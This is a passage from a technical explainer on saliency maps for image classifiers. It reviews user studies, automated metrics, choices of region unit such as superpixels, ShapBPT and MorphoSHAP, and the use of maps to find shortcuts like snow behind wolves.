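In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its answers for seven new images. Some saw no maps, some saw maps from one of six attribution methods, and a control group saw maps of whatever stands out visually, computed without the classifier. As in the cat and horse experiment, nobody saw maps of the new images. If they had, a map that only revealed the predicted label would have looked like an excellent explanation.

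Colin and colleagues express the usefulness of a method as a ratio:

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x))}{P(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x))}$$

The numerator is the probability that a person who has studied $K$ images with maps correctly predicts the classifier's answer $f(x)$ for a new image. The denominator is the same probability for people who studied the images without maps. After the first round of the husky and wolf setting, Grad-CAM users predicted correctly 77.6 percent of the time and people without maps 55.7 percent, a ratio of 1.39. The table gives the average accuracy over the three rounds.

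| | Husky and wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Map computed without the classifier | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Gradient map | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and occlusion were significantly better than no map in the husky and wolf setting. In the leaf setting, the significant improvements came from gradient maps, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. No method helped in the fox setting.

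The first two settings are good evidence that maps can teach people something about a model that they can use on new images. If people did better only because a colourful picture kept them interested, the control group's maps, which were computed without the classifier, should have helped too, but they didn't noticeably help in any setting.

Colin and colleagues considered whether the maps failed for the foxes because they were less faithful, more complicated, or too similar between the two classes. Their measurements supported only the third explanation. The highlighted areas of the two classes looked very similar by an automated measure, and across all methods and settings, the maps helped less when these areas looked more alike. The maps were not noticeably less faithful than in the other settings, judging by their deletion scores, and they were no more complicated, judging by how well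 a standard image format could compress them.

This fits the previous section's point that a map can't show which property of the highlighted area matters. But the comparison covers only three pairs of classes, which also differ in other ways. Colin and colleagues picked the fox pair because the classifier often made mistakes on it, so it is an extreme case.

#### Guessing the wrong label

Maps can also make people worse at predicting errors. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (Shen and Huang, 2020), online workers saw photographs that an ImageNet classifier had misclassified. They knew the correct label and had to guess which wrong label the classifier had given from five options, four of which were random ImageNet classes. Workers in the map condition saw five maps for each photograph: one from Grad-CAM, one from SmoothGrad, and three that left visible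 only the most important 20, 40 or 50 percent of the image.

In the first experiment, workers guessed correctly 73 percent of the time with maps and 81 percent without. The two conditions used different photographs, and most workers took part in both. A second experiment fixed this by using the same 200 photographs in both conditions, with a separate group of workers for each. Accuracy was again lower with maps, 63 percent compared with 73 percent without. Both differences were statistically significant. Shen and Huang also sorted the photographs by the probable reason for the classifier's error.

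| Probable reason for the error | Photographs | With maps | Without maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two classes look alike | 112 | 66% | 84% |
| The classifier looked at only part of the object | 44 | 57% | 52% |
| It chose another object in the photograph | 20 | 74% | 71% |
| It relied on the surroundings | 18 | 41% | 59% |
| The official label was wrong | 6 | 67% | 77% |

Only the differences for similar classes and for surroundings were significant. The results for similar classes may be due to the design of the task. If the classifier mistakes a kit fox for a red fox and the other options are unrelated objects such as a piano, people can find the answer by choosing the option that resembles the photograph. They don't need to know anything about the classifier, and five maps can only distract them. Small gains for partial views and for other objects are to be expected, since the location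 of the evidence suggests the answer there, but the gains observed could be due to chance.

Shen and Huang acknowledge that showing all the maps together may have made them less useful, so their result is better evidence against adding a page of heatmaps to an error message than against any single method.

#### A map designed to give the answer

*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (2023) tested whether better maps would fix these failures. It compared SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM with an oracle map, an artificial map designed to be easy to understand and to point strongly to the right answer. People used the maps to choose between models and to predict how a model would respond if the input were different, a task called counterfactual simulation.

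None of the maps, including the oracle, significantly improved performance on either task. The oracle may still have had some effect, but the result suggests that improving the attribution method may not be enough. Maps did help participants describe the models more accurately, so people can learn something true about a model from a map without being able to use it to choose between models or predict their behaviour.

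### Deciding with the model's help

In practice, many users care less about the classifier than about the picture. They have an image and a suggested label, and must decide whether to accept it. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested this with 320 members of the public. Participants saw a photograph, the label from a ResNet-34 and its confidence score, and had to say whether the label was right. One group saw nothing else. The others also saw one of the following:

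- a Grad-CAM heatmap
- a heatmap from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that keeps the score of the predicted class as high as possible
- a heatmap from a program that finds the most conspicuous object in a picture and takes no account of the classifier
- the three training images of the predicted class that the network considers most similar to the photograph

About half of the participants judged everyday ImageNet classes, and the other half judged dog breeds. The classifier labeled only a third of the test images correctly. It made ordinary mistakes on another third, and the rest were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered to make it fail.

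| Shown with the label and confidence score | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Conspicuous object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the three similar images were significantly better than Grad-CAM and the conspicuous-object map. On dog breeds, the three similar images and Extremal Perturbation were significantly worse than the confidence score alone.

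In one example, the network labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, another colourful bird. The heatmap highlighted the bird, which is consistent with either label. The three similar images showed real lorikeets, which have a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked. Similar images let people check the label themselves, but only if they can see the difference, which most people can't do for two closely related dog breeds.

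These percentages come from a set of images with far more errors than users would normally meet. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also calculated accuracy without the adversarial images, weighting the rest by how often each type occurs in the original datasets. They compared people with an automatic rule that accepts a label whenever the confidence score is high enough. On ImageNet, this rule was right 80.8 percent of the time. People with only the confidence score were right 84.8 percent of the time, and people with heatmaps did about 6 to 8 points better than the rule.

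The heatmaps that appeared to help people include the conspicuous-object map, which contains no information about the classifier. The help may therefore have come from something other than an explanation of the prediction, such as a reminder to look at the main object.

On the weighted set of dog breeds, the automatic rule was right 81.1 percent of the time. People who saw heatmaps or only the confidence score did worse, while people who saw similar images were right 82.9 percent of the time. Most participants knew too little about dogs to overrule the classifier successfully.

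Expertise in machine learning did not make heatmaps more useful. In a small follow-up with 11 researchers, the five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0 percent of the time, compared with 76.7 percent for the six who used similar images. Eleven people are too few for a firm conclusion, but participants in the larger ImageNet study also did better with similar images.

The review also covered 25 studies that compared standard saliency maps with extended maps or different kinds of explanation, and 76 percent of them found the standard maps inferior. Müller cautions that researchers often design such studies to show off a new method, so the comparison may not be neutral.

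HIVE, a 2022 study by Kim and colleagues, tested maps on an easier task. According to Müller, participants saw one image with four predicted classes and a map for each. The classes had neutral names such as "class 1", so only the maps distinguished them. Participants did better than chance overall, but not for some combinations of method and prediction. Beating chance is a weak result because without the maps participants could only have guessed. It shows that maps contain some usable information, but it doesn't show that they add anything to a label and a photograph.

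#### Doctors, chess players and learners

In the medical studies that Müller reviewed, specialists usually diagnosed no better with saliency maps than without them, even though they know what to look for. In one study, maps made physicians more accurate when the disease was present but also led them to diagnose it in healthy patients. In another, maps alone did not help, but maps shown with the classifier's predictions and confidence scores did, and that improvement may have come from the predictions rather than the maps. Experts who looked for mines in sonar images were also no more accurate with maps.

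The design of the map can affect how well specialists perform. When radiologists looked for bone fractures, only the more experienced were more accurate with detailed maps than with coarse ones. The less experienced did better with an ordinary heatmap than with one that used red and blue to indicate whether there was a fracture.

Experienced chess players chose better moves with one kind of saliency map. They chose worse moves with two other kinds, because those maps highlighted either too few or too many positions.

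The most consistent benefit in image-focused tasks came from using maps to teach people. In two studies, people who got maps as feedback while learning to tell similar classes apart were more accurate in a later test. A learner who doesn't know which part of a bird distinguishes two species gains a lot from being shown where to look. This works only if the classifier is right and the learner can see the difference once they look there.

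### Agreeing with wrong predictions

Several of the studies in the review found that maps made people agree with a classifier more often without making them more accurate. People tend to conclude that a prediction is correct when the map highlights an informative part of the image. But a classifier can use that part and still give the wrong label, as in the bee-eater example.

A small calculation shows what more agreement does to accuracy. Suppose a viewer accepts 80 percent of a classifier's correct labels and 50 percent of its wrong ones. With a heatmap, the classifier seems more competent, and the viewer accepts 90 percent of the correct labels and 60 percent of the wrong ones. The viewer is no better at telling them apart, since the gap is still 30 points. If $p$ is the share of labels that are correct, the viewer's accuracy changes by

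$$0.1\,p - 0.1\,(1 - p) = 0.1\,(2p - 1)$$

| Correct labels in the test | Accuracy without heatmap | Accuracy with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74% | 80% |
| 50% | 65% | 65% |
| 33% | 60% | 57% |

So the same change in behaviour looks helpful, neutral or harmful depending on how many wrong labels the researchers include. This could explain some of the disagreement between studies, and why showing people similar images of dogs led to the best results on the weighted set but worse results than the confidence score alone on the set with many errors. Nguyen and colleagues report that people who saw explanations generally accepted more labels, except those shown the conspicuous-object map, who rejected more.

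The calculation also suggests a less favorable explanation for the pattern in Müller's review. If maps make people more willing to agree with the classifier, people will do better in image-focused tasks when it is right and worse when it is wrong, even if they learn nothing from the highlighted area. The physicians who diagnosed more disease in both sick and healthy patients fit this explanation. In AI-focused tasks, a strange-looking map may make people doubt the classifier, which helps them predict its errors but not its successes. This fits the studies in which maps helped when the classifier was wrong but had no effect or did harm when it was right.

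A general shift towards agreement or doubt can't explain all the results. In one of the reviewed studies, maps made people agree more with the classifier's low-confidence predictions and less with its high-confidence ones. Their agreement became less selective, which is worse than just becoming more frequent. The leaf experiment showed real learning, because participants had to predict the classifier's answers for new images without a label to agree with.

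Better-looking maps may make the problem worse. Another study in the review found that well-placed, easily interpreted maps led people to accept both correct and incorrect predictions. The highlighted area gives viewers a reason to believe the label but no way to check it. Müller thinks this is probably why people with maps rarely do better than the classifier alone.

Researchers can detect over-agreement by reporting results separately for correct and wrong predictions. The overall accuracy of 80 percent in the table above doesn't show that the viewer now accepts 60 percent of the wrong labels. In a hospital, those could be the cases where the second opinion matters most.

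### Automated metrics and human performance

Since user studies take time and money, researchers usually use automated metrics, such as the deletion score, to compare attribution methods. Three of the studies above found little sign that these metrics predict how useful a map is to people.

Colin and colleagues compared the deletion scores of their six methods with how much each method helped participants. The relationship was weak and, if anything, negative. In the husky-versus-wolf and leaf settings, some of the methods with the best scores were among the least useful.

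Nguyen and colleagues tested localisation metrics, which compare a map with a hand-drawn box around the object. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest value lies inside the box. Another metric, intersection over union, divides the area shared by the map and the box by the total area they cover. If each covers 100 squares of a grid and they overlap in 50, the result is 50/150, or 0.33. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations between these metrics and people's accuracy were 0.22 or less. For Extremal Perturbation on ImageNet, and for both methods on dog breeds, they were between −0.12 and 0.07.

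This test used only images that the classifier had labelled correctly, so people were accurate whenever they agreed with it. The low correlations show that a well-placed map hardly affected whether people accepted a correct label. The test couldn't measure whether such a map helps people reject a wrong label, which is where it could be most valuable.

Kares and colleagues scored their maps on seven metrics. Guided Backpropagation scored best on four, including deletion, but Grad-CAM users performed best. The study also tested whether people estimated a class's accuracy better when its maps had better scores. Better deletion scores were associated with better estimates for Guided Backpropagation and LIME, but not significantly for Grad-CAM. Better localisation was associated with better estimates for Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation. Several other relationships were the opposite of what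 one would expect. For example, Grad-CAM and LIME users did worse on classes whose maps were more stable under small changes to the image.

These relationships are less certain than you might expect from the number of participants, because everyone judged the same 12 classes and each method therefore had only 12 different sets of maps. If the network's accuracy were unusual on two or three classes, people would misjudge those classes for reasons unrelated to the maps, and a metric could appear to matter by coincidence.

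The metrics fail as substitutes for users, which isn't surprising given what they measure. A deletion score compares the map with the classifier, and a localisation score compares it with the object, so neither depends on what the viewer needs to find out. In the bee-eater example, a heatmap that peaks on the bird scores a hit in the pointing game but gives people no reason to reject the wrong label.

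In some tasks, even large differences in map quality have no visible effect. When people estimated the age of faces with a classifier's help, they were as accurate with distorted maps as with normal ones. Müller suggests that participants already knew where to look but had difficulty estimating age from wrinkles. A better map would not have helped with that, and only a test with users could have revealed it. Such a test can be inexpensive. Colin and colleagues put the cost of evaluating one method in one of their settings at about $50.

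## When locating a region is informative

In the experiments by Colin and colleagues, Grad-CAM maps helped people predict the husky and wolf classifier, which relied on the background, but not the fox classifier. A map that shows only a rough location can answer a user's question if four conditions hold:

1. The rival hypotheses concern different places in the image.
2. The highlighted region has one obvious meaning for the question.
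3. The map is faithful at the scale of the region.
4. Hiding the region changes the output as the map suggests.

Take a photograph of a boat on water. A user wants to know whether the classifier relies on the boat or on the water, and considers both equally likely. After the user sees a map, the odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{water}\mid\text{map})}{P(\text{boat}\mid\text{map})}=\frac{P(\text{map}\mid\text{water})}{P(\text{map}\mid\text{boat})}\times\frac{P(\text{water})}{P(\text{boat})}$$

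The map is informative only if it would probably look different under the other hypothesis. The table shows three cases with made-up probabilities.

| Question | The map highlights | Chance of this map if the first answer is right | Chance if the second is right | Probability of the second answer after seeing the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat or water? | The water | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Shape or colour of the hull? | The hull | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
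| Boat or water? (map resembles edge detection) | The boat | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The map of the hull doesn't show whether the classifier used shape or colour, because both occupy the same pixels. Boat and water are in separate places, but the map that resembles edge detection still doesn't show which one the classifier used, because it would outline the boat whatever the classifier used.

The water also has several properties, such as its colour and its ripples, and the map doesn't show which of them the classifier uses. A user who only wants to know whether the classifier relies on the boat doesn't need that detail, since any property of the water is something other than the boat. But the map is not enough to tell the user whether the classifier would still recognise the boat on a green lake, because that depends on whether it uses colour or ripples.

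A map that is right about large areas can still be wrong about small ones. Grad-CAM's cells are often 32 pixels wide, so it may separate a boat from the sea but not a flag from the mast beside it.

Users can test whether the classifier relies on a highlighted region by hiding it. Suppose the boat probability is 0.90 for the whole photograph, 0.35 with a grey patch over the water, and 0.85 with one over the boat. This supports the hypothesis that the classifier relies on the water. Hiding an equally large piece of sky provides a comparison. If the probability is then 0.88, the drop to 0.35 isn't just the effect of adding a large grey patch.

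The result still depends on what replaces the water. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) proposes replacing LIME's grey superpixels with generated content, but here the test works only if that content isn't more water. If hiding the water has no effect, the classifier may still use it, because the boat alone may be enough for a high score.

### Averaging over pixels

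Scores for regions can be steadier than scores for single pixels. Suppose every pixel in a region has a true score of 0.01, and the method adds independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The noise in one pixel is ten times as large as the signal. Averaging the scores of 400 pixels, such as a patch of 20 by 20, leaves the signal at 0.01 but reduces the noise to

$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{400}} = 0.005$$

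The signal is now twice as large as the noise. If the noise follows a normal distribution, a pixel with a true score of 0.01 ranks above a pixel with a true score of zero only 53 percent of the time. Two regions of 400 pixels each rank in the correct order 92 percent of the time.

This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but neighbouring pixels often have similar errors. If the correlation between any two errors in the region is $\rho$, the noise in the average of $n$ pixels is

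$$0.1\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

With $n = 400$ and a correlation of only 0.1, the noise is 0.032, again larger than the signal. Even a million pixels would not bring the noise below 0.0316.

Averaging doesn't remove bias. If a method adds 0.02 to the score of every pixel along an edge, the average over those pixels is also 0.02 too high. Averaging also doesn't correct for a bad baseline. With the dark-spot detector and a black baseline, every pixel of a black spot gets a score of zero, so the average over the spot's 400 pixels is also zero.

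The region also has to match the pixels that contain the evidence. If only 40 of the 400 pixels have a true score of 0.01 and the rest have zero, the average signal is 0.001, a fifth of the noise. If half of the region counts for the class and half against it, the scores can cancel out in the average.

### Choosing the region

Researchers have tried several units besides single pixels.

| Unit | What determines its borders | Main weakness |
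|---|---|---|
| Pixel | The resolution of the image | Scores are noisy, and one pixel means little |
| Patch | A regular grid | The grid cuts across objects |
| Superpixel | Similar colours in neighbouring pixels | A poor division stays in place |
| Image-adapted partition | Colour, area and perimeter, with finer cuts where scores are high | Sharp outlines come from the photograph |
| Shape | Areas darker or brighter than their surroundings | Texture may not form a shape |

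#### Superpixels

*What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) analyses LIME on simple classifiers, including one that detects a fixed shape in a greyscale image. If the shape crosses $p$ superpixels, each of them gets a coefficient of about $1/2^{p-1}$ and all others get zero. This holds when LIME gives nearly equal weight to all the partly hidden copies of the image.

The formula follows from how LIME makes the copies. Each superpixel is visible in half of them, and the detector responds only when all $p$ superpixels are visible. If one of the $p$ is visible, the detector responds with probability $1/2^{p-1}$, the chance that the other $p-1$ are visible too. If it is hidden, that probability is 0. The weight is the difference between the two probabilities. The Shapley value of each superpixel, by comparison, is $1/p$.

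| Superpixels that the shape crosses | LIME weight of each | Shapley value of each | Responses expected in 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 500 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 250 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 63 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.125 | 4 |

LIME marks the correct superpixels in this setting, but the size of their weights depends on how the image is divided, even with the same detector. With eight superpixels, LIME estimates the weights from about four responses in 1,000 copies, so random variation could easily hide the weights.

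LIME's map for a shape detector depends only on which superpixels the shape crosses. A circle detector and a square detector would get the same map if both shapes crossed the same superpixels. LIME also colours a whole superpixel when the shape touches just one corner of it, so the coloured area can be much larger than the evidence.

Good superpixels are harder to find in real photographs. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that dividing an image into superpixels works badly when one object partly covers another, when the image is noisy, or when an object has a pattern such as zebra stripes. Noise can produce superpixels of very different sizes, which changes the areas that LIME marks. The paper proposes letting users draw regions by hand. This helps a doctor who wants to know whether a particular skin lesion matters to the classifier, but the user's expectations then determine which regions the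 method can find.

The algorithm that forms the superpixels matters too. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) compared several on biological images, including pictures of tobacco plants. Every alternative marked fewer irrelevant areas than Quickshift, a common choice for LIME. Compact Watershed, which makes small superpixels of similar size, did best. According to the paper, it would probably do worse when the evidence covers a large, uneven area, so no single algorithm is likely to suit every task.

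#### Partitions that follow the image

LIME can't correct a poor division after it has started. SHAP's partition explainer can refine its regions, but it always cuts rectangles in half. Rashid and colleagues combine refinement with borders that follow the image. Their method, ShapBPT, starts from single pixels and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest value of

$$\text{colour range}^2 \times \text{area} \times \sqrt{\text{perimeter}}$$

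All three quantities describe the merged region, and the squared colour range is a sum over the colour channels. Doubling the colour range quadruples the penalty for a merger, while doubling the area only doubles it. Two pieces of a white sail will therefore usually merge before either joins the blue sky. The mergers form a tree, and the method works down from the top, splitting the regions with the highest Shapley scores first.

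Rashid and colleagues compared ShapBPT, which uses this partition, with SHAP's rectangles, LIME and several gradient-based methods in seven experiments, including some on photographs, faces and defective hazelnuts. Overall, ShapBPT did better than the rectangles on insertion and deletion scores and on overlap with outlines of the objects. With only 100 model runs, it did better than most of the other methods.

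The method's advantage depends on the assumption that areas of similar colour and coherent shape have similar Shapley values. This is plausible for a white sail, but it would fail if a classifier used only one corner of the sail. The method might then spread the credit over the whole sail until it had made enough cuts to separate the corner from the rest.

On a vision transformer, ShapBPT's maps focused on the objects, while the other methods gave a lot of credit to the background. Rashid and colleagues count this as a success, but the transformer may have used the background. The sharp outlines in ShapBPT's maps come from colours in the photograph, so they are no evidence that the transformer distinguishes the object from its surroundings.

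In a small user study, 20 people ranked four maps for each of four photographs by how much the maps helped them understand the prediction. The table gives the results for the 80 rankings.

| Method | Ranked first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 |
| SHAP's rectangles | 6% | 3.24 |

The differences were statistically significant. However, the participants only reported which map seemed helpful, and nobody tested whether they understood the prediction better.

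#### Shapes with names

Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi argue in *MorphoSHAP* (September 2026) that choosing the unit is a central decision because it determines which players share the credit. Their method uses shapes as players. For each brightness level, it finds connected areas that are darker than that level and connected areas that are at least as bright, then fills any holes in them. Any two of the resulting shapes are either separate or nested. To limit the number of players, the method discards shapes that overlap too much with those already selected.

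Each shape gets one of eight size levels and a label such as "circle", "rectangle", "elongated" or "complex". Kernel SHAP then estimates each shape's Shapley value from 1,024 combinations of visible and grey shapes. The output might list a large elongated shape with a score of +0.41. Because the labels mean the same thing in every image, users can also count how often each kind of shape supports a class across a dataset.

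Pixels outside the selected shapes always stay visible, so evidence there never gets a score. If a small shape lies inside a larger one, hiding the small shape has no effect while the larger one is visible.

Ordinary maps don't show what the classifier uses in a region, and the labels may not either, because they describe only the region's outline. If a red circle on a traffic sign gets a high score, the classifier may be using its colour, and "circle" would then be a misleading explanation. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that their method may work less well when predictions depend on fine texture.

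The labels can also be wrong. On traffic signs, whose shapes are known, the better of two labelling programs found and named the correct shape in 74.4 percent of cases (67.8 percent for circles and 86.6 percent for triangles). The dataset-wide counts also need checking, because the share of rectangles for street signs is 46.2 percent in the paper's text but 10 percent in its table.

On ImageNet photographs, the method had an average insertion score of 0.876, compared with 0.847 for rectangular partitions and 0.792 for ShapBPT. Its deletion score, where lower is better, was 0.126, compared with 0.280 and 0.175 respectively. The method didn't score best on every test. ShapBPT, for example, had a better deletion score on galaxies and a better insertion score on birds. The scores also aren't fully comparable, because the researchers inserted and deleted whole shapes for their own method and other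 units for its competitors.

Using shapes doesn't solve the baseline problem either. In a test on 200 photographs and satellite images, replacing the grey filling with black lowered the insertion score from 0.875 to 0.786. Replacing it with white lowered the insertion score to 0.839 but improved the deletion score from 0.244 to 0.186, so whether grey or white is better depends on which score is used.

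#### The MorphoSHAP user study

Prabhakaran and colleagues also ran a user study with 43 people from seven countries, although one passage in the paper gives the number as 42. The study used 150 ImageNet photographs, each from a different class. Since many class names are obscure, participants saw them with a simple category, as in "Schipperke (Dog)". Each person was to view 20 photographs, with five maps from each of four methods.

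For each photograph, participants first saw one heatmap next to a version of the image showing only the most important area. They had to identify the object from four classes or choose "Not sure". For every method, the visible area was the same size as MorphoSHAP's most important shape. Participants then saw the whole photograph, the correct label and all four heatmaps, and selected the one or two heatmaps that gave the clearest and most accurate explanation.

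| Method | Objects identified correctly | Share of preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 91.7% | 15.2% |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% | 60.1% |
| ShapBPT | 85.6% | 24.6% |
| SHAP's rectangles | 81.6% | Not given in the text |

Accuracy differed significantly overall across the four methods. The paper concludes that MorphoSHAP significantly improves people's ability to identify the class, but Grad-CAM users were the most accurate, slightly ahead of MorphoSHAP users. MorphoSHAP users had the shortest median decision time, 6.78 seconds, but the differences in time were not significant. Participants clearly preferred MorphoSHAP and chose Grad-CAM much less often.

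The paper also reports 976 trials, but 43 people with 20 photographs each should give 860.

The identification task measures whether the visible area contains a recognisable piece of the object. Someone can recognise a dog's head without knowing anything about the classifier. If the classifier relied on grass, a faithful map would leave only grass visible, and participants would fail to name the dog. Matching the areas to MorphoSHAP's best shape may also have favoured that method, because its shape was always complete while the other methods' areas could stop partway across an object. Participants saw heatmaps without the shape labels, so the study doesn't show whether labels such as "large elongated structure" help anyone.

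### Naming the object a map points to

Researchers can also ask participants which of several objects a map is about, as Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues did with 200 people from 21 countries in *Disentangling Hallucinations* (June 2026). Their study used models that connect images and text, such as CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a description. A map for the word "dog" shows which parts of the picture contribute to the match.

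Such maps can highlight an object that the word doesn't describe. CLIP represents both pictures and words as lists of numbers and compares their directions. Suppose "dog" has the direction (1, 0) and "sheep" has (0.6, 0.8), and a patch showing a dog has the features (2, 0). The patch scores 2 for "dog" and 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for "sheep", although the picture contains no sheep. After rescaling, the two maps could look identical. Bilgiç and colleagues compared the names of all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found that every pair overlapped somewhat. The average similarity was 0.59, on a scale where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means the same direction.

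The correction removes any part of the word's direction shared with a list of related words. Removing the "dog" part from "sheep" leaves (0, 0.8), so the dog patch scores zero.

The test of the correction used 50 photographs, each showing at least two kinds of object. Five methods produced maps for three words per photograph, with and without the correction, for a total of 1,500 maps. Each participant saw 30 of these and one easy map as an attention check, which 98 percent passed. Without being told which word a map was for, participants chose between two objects in the picture and "None of them", and rated their confidence. After learning the correct answer, they rated how well the map had worked.

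The correction significantly improved accuracy, confidence and the final ratings. For accuracy, the test statistics were $F(4, 1950) = 87.1$ for the method and $F(1, 1950) = 149.8$ for the correction. These values imply that the method accounted for about 15 percent, and the correction for about 7 percent, of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. Both effects are large enough to matter, but much of the variation must have had other causes, such as differences between photographs.

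This task suits saliency maps because the two objects are in different places and a viewer only needs to recognise the object under the red area, without knowing why the model matched the word to the picture. The gain from the correction shows that separate places aren't enough if the maps for two words highlight the same object.

It is also debatable whether the uncorrected maps were wrong. In the example, the dog raises the score for "sheep" by 1.2, so a map that highlights the dog is faithful to that score. The corrected map, like a contrastive map, shows something different, closer to which part of the image looks like a sheep and not like a dog.

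### Maps compared with outlines

A map can point to the right object without showing the object's extent. Somani and Prasad (2025), in *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, compared maps for a ResNet-50 with outlines of birds, everyday objects and underwater scenes. The first number in each cell below is the overlap, measured as intersection over union. The second is localisation accuracy, a score from the research behind the pointing game, which checks whether a map's highest value falls on the object.

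| Method | Birds | Everyday objects | Underwater scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.70 / 0.96 | 0.70 / 0.94 | 0.55 / 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.66 / 0.81 | 0.55 / 0.78 | 0.57 / 0.78 |
| Occlusion | 0.48 / 0.65 | 0.44 / 0.80 | 0.66 / 0.87 |
| LIME | 0.48 / 0.86 | 0.46 / 0.75 | 0.42 / 0.88 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.31 / 0.82 | 0.40 / 0.78 | 0.29 / 0.90 |

The difference between locating an object and matching its outline is clearest in Kernel SHAP's results for underwater scenes. Its maps usually pointed to the object, with an accuracy of 0.90, but their overlap with the outline was only 0.29. High accuracy is less impressive if the objects are large, since a random point would hit an object that fills half the picture 50% of the time.

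The methods also disagreed. On everyday objects, the overlap between Grad-CAM and LIME maps of the same photograph was often below 0.4. A conclusion that depends on the exact border of the red area may therefore depend on which method the user chose.

Somani and Prasad also report that Grad-CAM covered only 50 to 60 percent of everyday objects on average. This is hard to reconcile with an overlap of 0.70, because intersection over union cannot be higher than the share of the object that the map covers. Part of the difference may arise because they measured coverage against outlines from SAM2, a program that outlines objects when given a few points as hints, but measured overlap against the datasets' own outlines.

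Their most encouraging result came from using the maps as hints for SAM2. They combined several maps of each photograph, then marked high-scoring points for SAM2 as object and low-scoring points as background. The resulting outlines had an average overlap of 78.4 percent with the correct outlines of everyday objects, compared with 79.4 percent for a system trained on complete outlines. Because SAM2 supplied the borders, this is little evidence that the maps are precise, but it shows that a rough location can be enough for a program already trained to outline objects.

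#### Radiologists' markings

In medicine, the exact location often matters more. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) measured how well seven saliency methods and a separate group of radiologists matched radiologists' outlines of findings on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but all of them did significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for small findings and those with complicated shapes. Grad-CAM also located findings better when the classifier was more confident.

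The coarse grid is one likely reason for the trouble with small findings. If a 10-by-10-pixel spot lies inside a 32-by-32-pixel Grad-CAM cell, and the map highlights exactly that cell, the overlap is 100/1,024, or about 0.10. Such a map could still direct a doctor to the correct part of the lung, but it couldn't show which of two neighbouring spots in the cell had influenced the classifier.

#### Overlap and faithfulness

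Low overlap with a radiologist's outline can mean that the map is wrong or that the classifier used something other than the finding. Overlap can't distinguish between these explanations because it measures how well the map locates the outlined object. The boat photograph shows how far overlap and faithfulness can differ if the mast makes up 20 percent of the boat's area.

| The classifier relies on | The map highlights | Overlap with the boat | Faithful? |
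|---|---|---|---|
| The whole boat | The whole boat | 1 | Yes |
| The mast | The mast | 0.2 | Yes |
| The water | The water | 0 | Yes |
| The water | The whole boat | 1 | No |

Overlap measures faithfulness only when we already know that the model uses the whole object. Rashid and colleagues tested such a case with an artificial model that ignores the background and outputs the share of the object's pixels that are visible. If half of the object is hidden, it outputs 0.5. The correct map for this model highlights all of the object's pixels equally and no others.

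For a trained network, a user who has the outline can hide the object and the background in turn, as in the boat example.

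## Finding shortcuts with saliency maps

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the developers wanted the model to learn, such as a watermark that appears mostly on pictures of horses. Finding shortcuts is probably the best use of saliency maps. The watermark and the horse are in different parts of the picture, so a user can notice the problem even from a rough map, regardless of how the classifier uses the watermark.

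### Snow behind the wolves

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier to see whether people would notice. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did, then trained a simple linear classifier on features from an early layer of a pretrained network. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

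The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course. They saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. The classifier got eight right and misclassified a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told wolves from huskies. They then saw the same photographs with LIME maps and answered again.

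| | Before the maps | After the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

At least 13 of the 15 students who had missed the snow mentioned it after seeing the maps. This is a large change, but no comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without maps, so some students might have noticed the snow anyway. The task was also fairly easy, since both errors pointed to the snow and almost half of the students mentioned it before seeing any maps.

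*LIMEtree* (2020) points out that LIME could miss a real snow shortcut if it hides a superpixel by filling it with its average colour. Hidden snow becomes an off-white patch that still looks like snow, so the classifier's output may hardly change. *LIMEtree* says this casts doubt on the importance of snow in the husky photograph. However, the model in its example can also answer "chihuahua", so it is not the wolf and husky classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues knew without LIME that their classifier relied on snow, from its answers to the 60 photographs.

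### The source tag on the horses

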